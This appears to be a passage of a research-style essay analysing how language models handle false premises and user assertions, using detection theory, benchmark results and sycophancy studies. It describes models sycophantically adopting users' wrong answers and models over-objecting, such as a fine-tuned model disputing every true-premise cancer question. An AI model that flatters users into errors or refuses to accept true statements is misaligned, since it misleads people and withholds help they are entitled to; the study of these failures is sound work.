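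None of these people were talking to a chatbot. Wang and colleagues studied people who were, drawing 500 messages that ended in a question mark from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. One author labeled 100 of them, skipping any that were not in English, were not really questions or needed expert knowledge to judge. Thirteen of the 100 had a false premise.

With a sample this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 21%. The labels are also uncertain, because second annotators disagreed with the first on 15 of the 100 messages, which is more than the number of false premises. If the second annotators also marked about 13 messages, the two rounds had only five or six marked messages in common, and about 20 messages were marked at least once. The sampling may also have biased the result, because it left out messages that need expert knowledge and requests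 with no question mark, which can contain false premises too ("Write a leaflet on feeding yeast with baking soda").

| Questions | When a premise counted as false | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELI5 | The top comment rejects it, at least partly | 26% | Yu and colleagues |
| ELI5 | The answer rejects it | 10% | Xu and colleagues |
| ELI5, answered by WebGPT's writers | The answer rejects it | 0% | Xu and colleagues |
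| Natural Questions, unanswerable only | One Wikipedia article does not support it | 21% | Kim and colleagues |
| Natural Questions, long answers only | The answer rejects it | 2% | Xu and colleagues |
| ChatGPT messages ending in "?" | An annotator judges it false | 13% | Wang and colleagues |

A larger sample would narrow the interval, but people could still disagree about which premises are false. Yu's team asked people to search the web and judge whether ELI5 questions had false premises, without showing them the top comment. These people scored 71 out of 100 on a measure that weights questions with true and false premises equally, while people who saw the comment scored 85. In 43% of the errors that the team analyzed, the label was open to dispute, and in another 23% websites contradicted each other.

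Synthetic benchmarks are no guide to real users here, because their designers choose the base rate, which can be as high as 100%.

We don't know exactly how often real users' premises are false, and this affects how often a model should object. Suppose a model has a d′ of 1.5, and missing a false premise is as bad as objecting to a true one. The best criterion is then 1.63 if 8% of premises are false and 0.88 if 21% are. The model should object to 19% of false premises in the first case and 45% in the second.

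### Plain answering against premise checking

Wang and colleagues, who found that plain answering did better than premise checking at a base rate of 13%, used four benchmarks that contain questions with true and false premises. CREPE supplied the Reddit questions, and (QA)² supplied real search queries. Syn-QA² creates false premises by swapping names in database facts, which produces questions such as what year Anne Frank gave birth to Goethe. The fourth benchmark, from *Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), consists of patients' questions about cancer.

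The team tested Gemini 3 Flash and several small open models. It compared plain answering with these alternatives:

- asking the model to look for errors before it answers, or to decide first whether the question has a false premise;
- letting a program optimize the system prompt, using either false-premise questions alone or both kinds;
- splitting the question into its premises, fact-checking each one and then answering;
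- changing the model itself, by fine-tuning it or switching off some of its attention heads (components that pass information between words).

Gemini 3 Flash also judged the replies, scoring each from 1 to 5. It gave a 5 to replies that corrected a false premise with a clear, good explanation, and to replies that answered a true-premise question directly without raising needless doubt.

The trade-off between the two kinds of question appeared in almost all settings. The table shows it for Gemini 3 Flash on Cancer-Myth without outside evidence. A false premise counts as caught if the reply scored 4 or 5, and a true premise counts as wrongly disputed if the reply scored 1 or 2. The last column applies these rates to 1,000 questions, 130 of which have a false premise.

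| Method | H | F | d′ | c | Errors per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answering | 29% | 0% | 2.0 | +1.6 | 92 |
| Prompt optimized on both kinds of question | 50% | 3% | 1.9 | +0.9 | 91 |
| Split into premises, fact-check, answer | 57% | 32% | 0.6 | +0.1 | 334 |
| Prompt optimized on false premises only | 97% | 75% | 1.2 | −1.3 | 656 |
| Decide whether a premise is false, then answer | 92% | 95% | −0.2 | −1.5 | 837 |

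(The first row uses the log-linear correction, because Gemini disputed none of the 100 true-premise questions.)

The method in the last row actually disputed slightly more true premises than false ones, so its objections told the user nothing.

On Cancer-Myth, however, plain answering and the prompt optimized on both kinds of question both score 4.65 with Gemini 3 Flash, weighted by the 13% base rate and averaged over the team's settings for outside evidence. At a base rate of 21%, the top of the interval for WildChat, the optimized prompt would score higher, 4.51 to 4.44. At 8%, plain answering would score higher, 4.78 to 4.73. The two methods have nearly the same d′, so the prompt mostly moved the criterion, and whether that helps depends on the base rate, which nobody knows precisely.

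Fine-tuning produced the most extreme result. Cancer-Myth has no reference answers for its true-premise questions, so the team trained Qwen2.5-7B on Cancer-Myth's false-premise questions and on true-premise questions from an unrelated dataset. Every cancer question the model saw in training therefore had a false premise. When tested, it disputed all 100 cancer questions with true premises. Qwen2.5-7B trained on both kinds of question from CREPE disputed only about 5% of CREPE's true-premise questions.

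### The fact-checking step

To find out where the checking methods go wrong, Wang and colleagues gave the models single premises already known to be true or false and asked for a one-word verdict of "true" or "false". Without outside evidence, Gemini 3 Flash was right about 93 of 100 false premises from Cancer-Myth but only 38 of 116 true ones. Its H was therefore 93% and its F 67%, with a d′ of about 1.0 and a c of about −1.0. The small models accepted even fewer true premises. OLMo-3-7B called all the false premises false, but also 96 of the 116 true ones. Med42-8B, a model specialized in medicine, recognized only 36 of the true premises.

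Web search hardly changed this. With search, Gemini was right about 96 of the false premises and 36 of the true ones. On Syn-QA², where the premises are simple facts about named people and things, Gemini accepted 74% of the true premises without search and 76% with it. Giving Gemini retrieved passages made it reject more of the true premises on both benchmarks.

Search had a much larger effect on one of the full methods. When Gemini first decided whether a cancer question contained a false premise and then answered, search cut its objections to true premises from 95% to 1%, but also its corrections of false ones from 92% to 28%. The method then behaved much like plain answering. It is unclear why search moved the criterion so far here and so little when Gemini judged single premises.

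A checker's errors also add up within a question. A set of 53 questions that Kim and colleagues analyzed averaged about 2.5 premises each. If a checker wrongly rejects 24% of true premises, as Gemini did on Syn-QA² with web search, and its errors are independent, it will reject at least one premise in 56% of questions with three true premises. A method that objects whenever it rejects any premise therefore needs a much lower error rate per premise than the rate its developer will accept per question.

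### Models that rarely object

RPCBench, a benchmark of flawed recommendation requests by Chen and colleagues, shows nearly the opposite. The models it tests act as shopping or reading assistants and can see the user's history and a catalog. In one test case, the user asks for an alternative to a restaurant because it is closed on Sundays, although the listing gives its Sunday hours. The instructions don't tell the model to look for such faults.

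The team ran 11 models on 400 matched pairs of sound and faulty requests, giving 4,400 replies to each kind. The models objected in 2,176 of the replies to faulty requests (49%) and in only 24 of the replies to sound ones (0.55%). These rates give a d′ (how well the models told faulty requests from sound ones) of about 2.5 and a c (their bias against objecting) of about +1.3.

With these rates and a base rate of 13%, about 93% of objections would be justified. The threshold would suit someone who thinks a false objection is about four times as bad as a miss, whereas Gemini's threshold as a fact-checker on Cancer-Myth would suit someone who thinks a miss is about 18 times as bad as a false objection.

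### Why checkers object more than assistants

The two studies used different models and material, which could explain some of the contrast. But the contrast also appears with the same model and questions. On Cancer-Myth, Gemini 3 Flash had a criterion of +1.6 and a d′ of 2.0 when it simply answered, and a criterion of about −1.0 and a d′ of 1.0 when it judged single premises.

*Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar shift in another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to the project page, adding a precautionary prompt raised corrections of false premises from 41% to 88% but lowered correct handling of true ones from 96% to 68%. The criterion moved from about +1.0 to −0.4, and d′ stayed near 1.5 or 1.6. The paper's abstract gives 80% and 59% for the prompted model, which would mean that d′ fell to about 1.1. On either set of figures, the prompt made the model much more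 skeptical and improved discrimination slightly at best.

One likely reason is that checking reverses the burden of proof. Wang and colleagues conclude that their fact-checking models reject premises they cannot prove. The models had to answer "true" or "false" and could not answer "unknown", so when they could neither confirm nor refute a premise, they usually chose "false". An assistant that is equally unsure can just answer the question, since it needs a reason to object.

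The request to check may also change the base rate the model assumes, because people seldom ask for a check on something obviously fine. The prompts for the checking methods also included worked examples, and the team had set aside two questions with false premises and two with true ones from each benchmark for this purpose. A model that took these as typical would assume a base rate of 50%. Raising the assumed base rate from 13% to 50% lowers the best criterion by 1.9 at a d′ of 1.0 and by about 1 at a d′ of 2.0. This could account for a good part of the 2.6-point drop in Gemini's criterion, though the team did not test this explanation.

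Assistants also leave out doubts they raised in their own reasoning. Chen and colleagues compared the reasoning of seven models with their final replies. In their reasoning, the models identified the fault in the request in about 79% of cases, but they mentioned it in only 58% of replies. They left out faults most often when the request was merely vague, as when someone asks which of two benches is better for heavy lifting without giving a weight. They omitted 73% of the faults they had identified in such requests, compared with 12% when the request depended on information missing from the catalog.

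Some of this silence is reasonable, since a vague request does not always need a challenge. But a checker's only job is to report what it finds, so it has less reason to leave out a doubt. The figures on the models' reasoning cover only faulty requests, so they do not show whether the models also raise many unfounded doubts about sound ones. If they do, making them voice every doubt would mostly lower their threshold for objecting, to sound requests as well as faulty ones.

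### How pooling and difficulty distort the estimates

The figures of 2.5 and +1.3 for RPCBench pool the replies of 11 models, so they may not match any single model. In the worked example, the skeptical and trusting models both have a d′ of 1.53. Pooling their replies gives an H of 75% and an F of 25%, which yields a d′ of 1.35, lower than either model's, and a c of 0, which matches neither model's.

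The 11 models detected between 19% (Llama-3.1-8B) and 60% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of the full set of faulty requests. The 24 false objections could be spread evenly among the models or come mostly from one. If one model with a 60% hit rate made all 24, its F would be 6% and its d′ about 1.8. Another model with the same hit rate and no false objections would have a d′ of about 3.3.

Some faults are also easier to spot than others. The models caught 10% of the vague requests, 63% of those that contradicted themselves or the visible data, and 77% of those that relied on missing information. If F is 0.55% for all three types, d′ rises from 1.3 for vague requests to 3.3 for missing information, and c falls from +1.9 to +0.9, although the threshold is the same. The contradictory requests are the closest match to false premises, because a vague request need not state anything untrue. For contradictory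 requests, d′ is about 2.9 and c about +1.1.

Mixing easy and hard items causes a further problem, because it makes the measured d′ depend on the threshold. If half the false premises in a test have a d′ of 1.3 and half have a d′ of 3.3, the combined results give a d′ of about 2.4 at the threshold of the RPCBench models. At the threshold where Gemini wrongly rejected 67% of true premises, they give about 1.6, even though the model separates each kind of item from true premises just as well as before. Part of the fall in sensitivity between Gemini's plain answers and its fact-checking could therefore come from the mixture of items.

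The way Zhu's team built Cancer-Myth probably also widens the gap. They had a model write patients' questions around 994 common myths and kept the ones that another model run answered without correcting the supposed mistake. Physicians then reviewed a selection, confirming a false premise in 585 questions and finding none in 150, which became the true-premise set. Both sets therefore come from questions that models had answered without objecting, and a model asked to verify the answers had flagged the missing objections as errors. This lowers both H and F for plain answering and tends to raise F for checkers. Gemini 3 Flash was not used in the selection, so the effect on its results depends on how closely it resembles the older models that were.

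CREPE's questions did not go through this kind of selection. Gemini 3 Flash with plain answering corrected 71% of CREPE's false premises and disputed fewer than 0.5% of the true ones, which gives a d′ above 3.1 and a c of at least +1.0. This result may somewhat overstate the model's ability, because the questions and their top comments have been online since 2019 or earlier and could have been in its training data. Qwen2.5-7B corrected only 24% of the same false premises and disputed about 2% of the true ones, for a d′ of about 1.3 and a c of about +1.4. Both models leaned toward accepting premises, but Gemini was much better at recognizing which ones were false.

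## How much a user's word counts as evidence

When a user states a premise, the model can consider both how plausible the claim is and the fact that the user made it. People usually know something about what they are saying, so their word makes a claim more credible. A model that ignores this evidence will dispute facts users can easily check, such as what is in their medicine cabinets, but giving it too much weight will lead the model to accept users' mistakes.

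### The likelihood ratio of an assertion

It is easy to confuse how probable a claim was before the user made it with how much the user's making it should raise that probability. Bayes' rule keeps them apart:

odds of truth afterwards = odds of truth beforehand × P(user makes the claim | it is true) / P(user makes the claim | it is false)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio of the assertion. If a user would say the same thing whether or not it was true, the ratio is 1 and the assertion provides no evidence.

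Suppose a question has two possible answers and a user gives the right one 80% of the time. The user is then four times as likely to make a claim if it is true as if it is false (0.8/0.2), so hearing the claim multiplies the odds that it is true by 4. If a model starts out 60% sure the claim is false, the odds that the claim is true go from 2 to 3 up to 8 to 3, and the probability that it is false drops to about 27%. If the model starts out 99% sure, the odds go from 1 to 99 up to 4 to 99, and the model is still about 96% sure the claim is false. The user's word multiplies the odds by the same amount in both cases, but it changes which answer is more likely only in the first.

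| Model's confidence that the claim is false | After a user who is right 60% of the time | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 27% | 7% |
| 80% | 73% | 50% | 17% |
| 90% | 86% | 69% | 32% |
| 99% | 98.5% | 96% | 84% |

The model should change its answer when the user's reliability exceeds its confidence in that answer. Yang and Yeung (2026) built a test on this rule in *Resist, Update, Reject*. In the test, a source contradicts the model's answer and states its own accuracy.

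The table shows only what the model should believe. Whether it should object also depends on how harmful it would be to object to a true claim or accept a false one. A 27% chance that a claim about warfarin is false is more than enough reason to mention the doubt.

### Counting the user's reliability only once

The base rates in the previous section already reflect how reliable users are, because they describe premises that users had stated. The 13% that Wang and colleagues found, for example, is the chance that a premise is false given that a user has stated it. A developer who started from this figure and multiplied the odds of truth by 4, on the grounds that users are right 80% of the time, would count the users' reliability twice and wrongly raise the chance that the premise is true from 87% to 96%.

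For the model with a d′ of 1.5, this mistake raises the criterion from 1.27 to 2.19, so it catches 7% of false premises instead of 30%.

There are two correct ways to calculate how likely a user's statement is to be true. A developer can start from the base rate of true premises among those users state, then update on other evidence, such as stored facts and search results. Or the developer can start from the model's confidence in the claim before the user spoke, then update on the user's statement. The second method needs a confidence that the user hasn't influenced, such as one measured by asking the model the same question in a neutral prompt.

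The base rate alone is not enough to work out the likelihood ratio. Users' premises could be true 87% of the time because users judge doubtful claims well, or because they mostly state things nobody would doubt. In the second case, a user's word is weak evidence for a claim to which the model assigns a low probability.

A model should not count a claim as new evidence when a user repeats it without giving a new reason. If a model multiplied the odds that a claim is true by 4 each time an 80% reliable user asserted it, four assertions would take the model from 99% sure that the claim is false to 72% sure that it is true. If a user and a model both picked up a misconception from the same websites, they are not independent sources, so their agreement should also count for less.

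### Whether a bare assertion deserves any weight

The case for giving some weight to a claim that comes with no argument or proof goes like this:

1. People have some access to the truth of what they state, so they are more likely to make a claim if it is true than if it is false.
2. Some of what they know is not already in the model's information.
3. Anything more likely to happen if a claim is true than if it is false should raise the probability of the claim.
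4. A user's bare assertion should therefore raise the model's probability that the claim is true.

Step 3 is Bayes' rule, so the disagreement is about the first two steps.

Users often ask about things that confuse them. People who ask a chatbot about yeast probably know less about it than the average baker, since many of them have had dough fail. For a popular myth, the likelihood ratio could be close to 1, because people repeat that goldfish have a three-second memory after hearing it, whether or not it is true. This is a good reason to give such claims almost no weight, but it doesn't apply to a user who reads out the quantity of yeast from a recipe.

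Other users are testing the model or trying to manipulate it. Suppose 10% of users always assert the false answer, and the other 90% are right 80% of the time. The likelihood ratio falls from 4 to about 2.6, and a model that was 60% sure the user's claim was false should now end up 37% sure, instead of 27%. Deliberate liars would have to make up 37.5% of users to cancel out the honest ones. But people lie selectively. Someone who wants access to an account will lie about owning it and tell the truth about the weather, so the average user's honesty is a poor guide when a user would gain from lying.

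The calculation already allows for the most common objection, that the model often knows more than the user, because the model's knowledge determines the odds it starts from. If the model is rightly 99% sure, the user's word barely changes its estimate. This answer fails if the model is overconfident. Gemini 3, for example, was sure that the year was 2024, but Karpathy was living in 2025 and was a much better source on the date. Where the model already has everything the user is relying on, as with textbook chemistry, the user's opinion adds little.

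A user's assertion can also help by prompting the model to recheck its answer. In *SemVerBench*, Chen and Liu (2026) asked models whether a given software version met a stated requirement, a question with a definite answer. On 61 hard items, they added a tentative hint from the user. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 67% with no hint, 97% with a correct hint and 74% with a false one, so it used what the hint said. GPT-5.1 scored 39% with no hint, 56% with a correct hint and 57% with a false one, so GPT-5.1 may have benefited just from rechecking. Chen and Liu ran this experiment only once.

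### How models weigh users against other sources

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) propose in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that sycophantic endorsement of false claims is largely a case of a more general behavior, in which the model revises its answers in response to what it reads and gives the user's opinion too much weight. People usually describe sycophancy instead as an attempt to please the user.

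The researchers tested two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. They took questions a model had answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing a plausible wrong option. The sentence attributed that option to the user ("I believe the answer is..."), an acquaintance, or a more credible-sounding source, such as a professor, textbook or lookup tool.

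All of these sources changed some of the models' answers. The credible ones changed far more answers than the user did, and the user changed more than the acquaintance did. The models followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a higher past accuracy (20%, 50% or 90%). When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong options, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

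To test whether the models were trying to please the user, the researchers compared a version in which the user would see the answer and could respond with one in which only a private grader would see it. Both prompts specified that only correctness affected the score. The user's wrong opinion had about the same effect in both versions, and separate checks confirmed that the models understood who would see their answers. This is good evidence that the models were not adjusting their answers to their audience, but training on human approval could still have created a habit that persists when the user won't see the answer.

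#### Opus 5 and Sonnet 5

Shapira and colleagues then asked whether models that resist users also resist good evidence. The model had first answered half of the questions wrongly, and for these the user or source endorsed the right answer. Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time. For Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%.

A model that weighed evidence well would treat a bare opinion and a credible source very differently. Opus treated them almost the same, although it would look much better than Sonnet on a test of sycophancy alone. The distance between the two rates, measured in the same way as d′, is about 0.2 for Opus and 1.3 for Sonnet. Sonnet is therefore more sensitive to who is speaking, even though it gives way far too easily. The comparison is rough, because Sonnet's 98% is close to the maximum and Opus may have been surer of its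 answers.

Changes within a single model are not open to that last explanation. Adding system prompts against sycophancy, which mentioned only the user, also made models less willing to follow credible sources. The researchers also tried changing the internal activations of the two open-weight models in their study. The drop in following the user and the drop in following the source had a correlation of 0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for the open-weight ones. (These figures describe the drops that the remedies caused. They are not correlations between the two habits across models.)

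Yang and Yeung trained Qwen2.5-7B to hold firm against bare pressure and to update on testimony, with labels that did not depend on the source's reliability. As they put more weight on updating, the model's acceptance of a reliable source rose from 0% to 97%, but the share of cases in which it held firm against a source no more accurate than chance fell from 85% to 0%. Giving every speaker more weight mostly makes a model readier to accept any claim, true or false (a shift in its criterion), while weighting speakers by reliability can help it tell true claims from false ones (its sensitivity).

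#### Removing the weights behind sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues also looked for a shared mechanism inside Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used 512 examples to estimate how much setting each of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) to zero would suppress sycophantic replies. They protected the weights that mattered most for neutral questions and ordinary instructions, then set to zero the 1,000 remaining weights that seemed most important for sycophancy, about one in ten million.

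On new questions with similar wording, Llama gave way to the user 37.5% of the time, down from 57.4%, while setting 1,000 random weights of similar size to zero made no difference. Performance on most general tasks barely changed, but both models also became less responsive to credible sources, including when those sources were right. The table gives the average shift toward the asserted answer, in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds).

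| Assertion | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User, wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Credible source, right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

The intervention reduced useful updating more than sycophancy in Llama (53% versus 35%), but reduced sycophancy more in Qwen (42% versus 25%).

The figures also show roughly how far these models overrate the user. A shift of 5.59 multiplies the odds by about 270. On a question with four options, a shift that large would be justified if the user were correct about 99% of the time and their wrong answers were spread evenly over the other options. Qwen's shift of 16.37 multiplies the odds by more than ten million, which suggests that these models' answer probabilities are too extreme to interpret literally as beliefs.

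When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from credible sources, 39% of the weights they found in Llama and 30% in Qwen were the same as before. The overlap was 85% in Llama and 70% in Qwen when they repeated the original selection with new examples of sycophancy, and about 1% when they selected for recall of facts. Sycophancy and the models' response to credible sources therefore rely partly on the same weights.

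Other evidence suggests that a model's trust in users is partly separate from its trust in sources. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, compared the effect of a user who claims to be an expert and that of a "verified source" when each endorses the same wrong answer. They found a pattern of internal activity associated with each cue and removed it. In Qwen3.5-27B, removing the source pattern cut agreement with the source by 70 percentage points and agreement with the user by 17. Removing the user pattern cut agreement with the source by 11 points and agreement with the user by 42. Two of the other three models gave similar results, and in the third the researchers could not separate the effects. It therefore seems possible to reduce a model's trust in users while leaving its trust in sources mostly intact.

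### Telling sycophancy from rational updating

If a user's opinion is evidence, a model that changes its answer after hearing it isn't necessarily being sycophantic. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) control for this by asking a model for the probability of an outcome, such as how an unfinished conversation will end, in three versions of a prompt. In the first, nobody gives an opinion; in the second, a named person believes the outcome will happen; in the third, the user does. The difference between the model's answers to the last two measures how much more an opinion sways the model when it is the user's.

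When the researchers asked directly for a probability, this extra influence multiplied the odds by about 1.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.08 for GPT-4o mini and 3.2 for Llama 3.2 1B. The control assumes that the user and the named person are equally well placed to know. That is reasonable when the conversation is a stranger's, but a user describing their own negotiation would deserve more weight than an acquaintance describing it.

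Atwell and colleagues also compare the model's answers with its own other estimates. They ask for the probability of the outcome X before any evidence, and for the probability of the evidence E if X happens and if it doesn't. Bayes' rule then gives the answer that would be consistent:

P(X | E) = P(E | X)P(X) / [P(E | X)P(X) + P(E | not X)P(not X)]

The user's support for X increased the model's error when the model had already moved too far toward X, and generally reduced it when the model had not moved far enough. Much of this is arithmetic, since raising an estimate that is already too high must make it worse. But the result does show that a sycophantic shift can bring a model closer to the right answer for the wrong reason.

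The formula for this second measure includes the evidence E but has no term for the user's opinion. A complete version would multiply the odds of X by the likelihood ratio of the opinion. Without that term, any weight the model gives the user's opinion counts as an error, even though the researchers start from the premise that an opinion can be evidence. They also fine-tuned models to give the same estimate in all three versions of the prompt. The user's opinion carries no information in that training data, so the training rewards models for ignoring it.

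Ideally, a model would ignore the user's opinion on some subjects. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) used 349 propositions about which users were unlikely to know anything the model didn't, and screened out prompts that offered new evidence. It measured how far the belief expressed in a model's reply moves with the belief expressed by the user, both in log-odds. A score of 100 means the reply moves as far as the user does, and 0 means it doesn't move.

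In August 2026, on a test of how much a model's confidence in a claim shifts with the user's, Claude Fable 5 scored about 1 in conversation and GLM-5.2 scored 28. At a score of 28, if a user who seems 20% sure of a claim gets a reply that conveys 50% confidence, a user who seems 80% sure would get one that conveys 68%. When users gave the model a task that assumed the claim, Fable scored 19 and GLM scored 70. Botas and colleagues warn that an unreasonably rigid model could also score well, since the test does not include users who bring good evidence. A score of 0 would be bad if the claims were about the user's own prescriptions, because the user's word is evidence about those.

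### Claims about the user's own life and beliefs

A model usually has no information about a user's life except what the user tells it. A user's claim about their own life can be very improbable beforehand and still deserve belief. Suppose users are spread evenly over 10,000 towns and, when they say where they live, name the wrong town 5% of the time, with the mistakes also spread evenly. A given user then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of living in Leeds. Someone from Leeds would name it 95% of the time, and someone from elsewhere only about once in 200,000 times. The likelihood ratio is about 190,000, which is large enough to outweigh the low prior, so the model should be 95% sure that a user who claims to live in Leeds does live there.

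By the same reasoning, a user's report of surprising news is some evidence that it is true. The capture of a president was improbable on any given morning, but people could have reported countless other events and seldom invent that one. Such a report is weaker evidence than a user's claim about their home town, because hoaxes favor dramatic events.

Users know what they have seen and felt better than they know what it means. A user who says "I came out in a rash after taking penicillin" is reporting an observation, but "I'm allergic to penicillin" is a conclusion, and many people who believe it turn out not to be allergic when tested. A model should still take the claimed allergy seriously when suggesting a drug, because wrongly dismissing it could be far worse than wrongly accepting it. Users also know facts such as their own age, but a model should give claims like "I'm over 18" less weight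 than that knowledge would suggest, because users can gain something by lying.

People are also the best authorities on what they believe. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, gave ten open-weight models statements of the form "I believe that X", followed by "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes whether or not X is true, but the models gave it 28 percentage points less often when X was false. The gap was 50 points when "I vaguely remember" replaced "I believe", and it reversed to −14 points with "I seriously doubt".

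The models seem to have answered whether X is true instead of whether the user believes it. When X was false, they were right about the user's belief in only 25% of cases where their reasoning checked the facts, compared with 76% where it didn't. Telling them not to check the facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48% to 81% for phrases such as "I believe" and "I think". Such a message contains two premises, that the user believes X and that X is true, and a model needs to treat them separately. It can confirm that the baker believes baking soda feeds yeast and add that it doesn't.

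### Claimed expertise

A nurse is more likely than most people to be right about a dose, so a nurse's word should have a higher likelihood ratio. But "I'm a nurse" is another assertion the model has to weigh. Suppose real nurses are right about a certain kind of claim 95% of the time, which gives a ratio of 19. If one in five people who claim to be nurses is not, and these false nurses are right 70% of the time, the group as a whole is right 90% of the time and the ratio drops to 9. If the false nurses are trying to get something and are right only 30% of the time, the ratio drops to about 4.6.

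Models seem to give a lot of weight to labels that anyone can write. In Kumar and Chopra's study, a note attributing a wrong answer to "the verified source" overturned 45% to 88% of correct answers in seven of the eight models. A user who claimed expertise had less effect on most of them. In Shapira and colleagues' tests, a user's report of what a lookup tool had returned swayed most models nearly as much as a real result from the tool. A model should discount such a report for the chance that the tool is wrong and for the chance that the user is misreporting the result.

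A record of accuracy is better evidence than a title, provided the record is real. Yang and Yeung trained models on sources with stated reliabilities, and the trained Qwen model usually kept its answer when "a senior expert" had an audited accuracy of only 50%. But that figure came from the source's own message, and the model had not learned to check where such figures came from. When a separate audit contradicted the source's claim about itself, the model followed the audit in only 25% of cases, down from 46% before training.

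### Trusting some groups more than others

The same calculation could justify trusting some groups of users more than others. Suppose that members of one group are right about a certain kind of claim 90% of the time and members of another 80% of the time. A model that starts out 85% sure such a claim is false should become 61% sure it is true if someone in the first group makes it, and 41% sure if someone in the second group does. Although the groups differ only modestly in reliability, a model that objects whenever a claim is more likely false than true will believe everyone in the first group and contradict everyone in the second, including those who are right.

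This policy makes the fewest errors overall if the figures are right. But a model would usually have to infer a user's group from spelling, dialect or a name, and its training data may contain prejudices about who is reliable. The errors would also repeatedly affect the same people. Philosophers call it testimonial injustice when prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker less credibility than they deserve. Even if the figures are accurate and no prejudice is involved, a patient whom doctors have often disbelieved can reasonably complain when a chatbot also disbelieves them because of how they write.

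Weighing how a user knows something is easier to defend than weighing who the user is. Anyone who has read the label on a bottle is more likely to be right about the dose, whatever group they belong to. Professional training counts in the same way when it bears on the claim. This approach can still treat groups unequally, because their access to training and documents differs. A developer can at least test for unequal treatment by sending a model the same true claims in different dialects and comparing how often it objects.

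## How the training mixture sets the criterion

Developers usually set the criterion indirectly, through the training examples they choose. The share of those examples that contain false premises largely determines how readily the model will object.

### The mixture as an offset

Fine-tuning usually adjusts a model to minimize *log loss*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the reply in each training example. Take all the training messages that give the model the same evidence, and let p be the share of them whose premise is false. Suppose the training replies object to every false premise and to no true one. If the model gives a total probability of q to replies that object, its average loss on these messages is

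−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

This is lowest when q = p. With enough training, the model therefore learns the probability that the premise is false, as it stood in the training set. Bayes' rule splits the log-odds of that probability into two parts:

ln[q / (1 − q)] = ln(likelihood ratio) + ln[π / (1 − π)]

The first part depends on the message, while the second is a fixed offset that depends only on π, the base rate of false premises in the training set. The offset is 0 when half of the training premises are false, −2.2 when a tenth are, and −4.6 when a hundredth are. Repeating every false-premise example k times adds ln k to the offset.

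A model that always gives the more probable kind of reply objects when these log-odds are above zero. Its criterion is then

c = ln[(1 − π) / π] / d′

This is the formula for the best criterion when both errors are equally bad, except that it uses the training set's base rate instead of the users'. Training on a representative sample of users' messages would therefore produce the right criterion if both errors are equally bad. Training on any other mixture produces the right criterion for some other population, although a developer who knows both base rates can correct for the difference.

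### Sampled replies

Chatbots usually pick their words at random, in proportion to the probabilities the model assigns. If a model has learned that a premise has a 30% chance of being false, it will object in about 30% of its replies, whereas a model that objects only when that chance is above 50% would never object. The table compares these two methods for a model with a d′ of 1.5.

| False premises in training | H with a threshold | F with a threshold | H when sampling | F when sampling |
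|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | under 0.1% | 7% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 24% | 1% | 32% | 8% |
| 30% | 57% | 9% | 55% | 19% |
| 50% | 77% | 23% | 69% | 31% |

A model that samples its responses objects exactly as often as premises were false in training, provided it receives the same kind of messages. The number of false premises it misses then equals the number of true premises it objects to. At a base rate of 13%, sampling produces 165 errors per 1,000 messages, while using a threshold produces 110.

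Sampling also distorts the measurements. At 13%, the sampled replies give a d′ of about 1.0 and a c of about +0.8, instead of 1.5 and +1.27, because the random choice adds noise to the decision. Two tests of the same model can therefore give different values for its sensitivity just because their sampling settings differ. Lowering the *temperature*, a sampling setting, makes likely words even more likely and brings the model closer to a fixed threshold.

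### A reward of 0 or 1

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Suppose a reply gets a reward of 1 for objecting to a false premise or accepting a true one, and 0 otherwise. If a premise has probability p of being false, objecting gets an average reward of p and accepting gets 1 − p, so the model maximizes its reward by always objecting when p is above one half and never objecting when it is below. The training mixture still sets how much evidence the model needs before it objects, because p depends on the base rate of false premises, but training no longer pushes the model to object 30% of the time to a premise with a 30% chance of being false.

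Many developers also penalize the model for moving away from its starting version, so that version's habits partly survive training. The best log-odds of objecting are the starting log-odds plus (2p − 1)/β, where p is the probability that the premise is false and β is the strength of the penalty. If a model starts out objecting 1% of the time and β is 0.2, it should end up objecting only 36% of the time to a premise that is 90% likely to be false.

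A model that almost never objects learns to object very slowly at first, because it seldom produces an objection for training to reward. The average reward changes with the log-odds of objecting at a rate of q(1 − q)(2p − 1), and q(1 − q) is 0.25 at q = 0.5 but only 0.0099 at q = 0.01. Once objections become more common, their frequency rises quickly. If training stops after a fixed number of steps, a small difference in the mixture could therefore determine whether the model reaches this faster phase.

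### True premises that nobody labeled

Fine-tuning data also contain thousands of ordinary requests with true premises and replies that simply help. Log loss treats these as examples of acceptance, even though nobody labeled them that way. Suppose a developer writes 1,000 examples with false premises and 1,000 with true ones, then mixes them with 20,000 ordinary requests. The ordinary requests lower the share of false premises from 50% to 4.5%. At a d′ of 1.5, this raises the criterion from 0 to 2.0 and cuts the hit rate from 77% to 10%.

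That calculation assumes the model can't tell the special examples from the ordinary ones. If it can tell them apart by style or subject, it will learn a separate offset for each kind. It may then object readily to messages that resemble the special examples and hardly ever to others. The relevant π is the share of false premises among training messages that look like the one it is answering.

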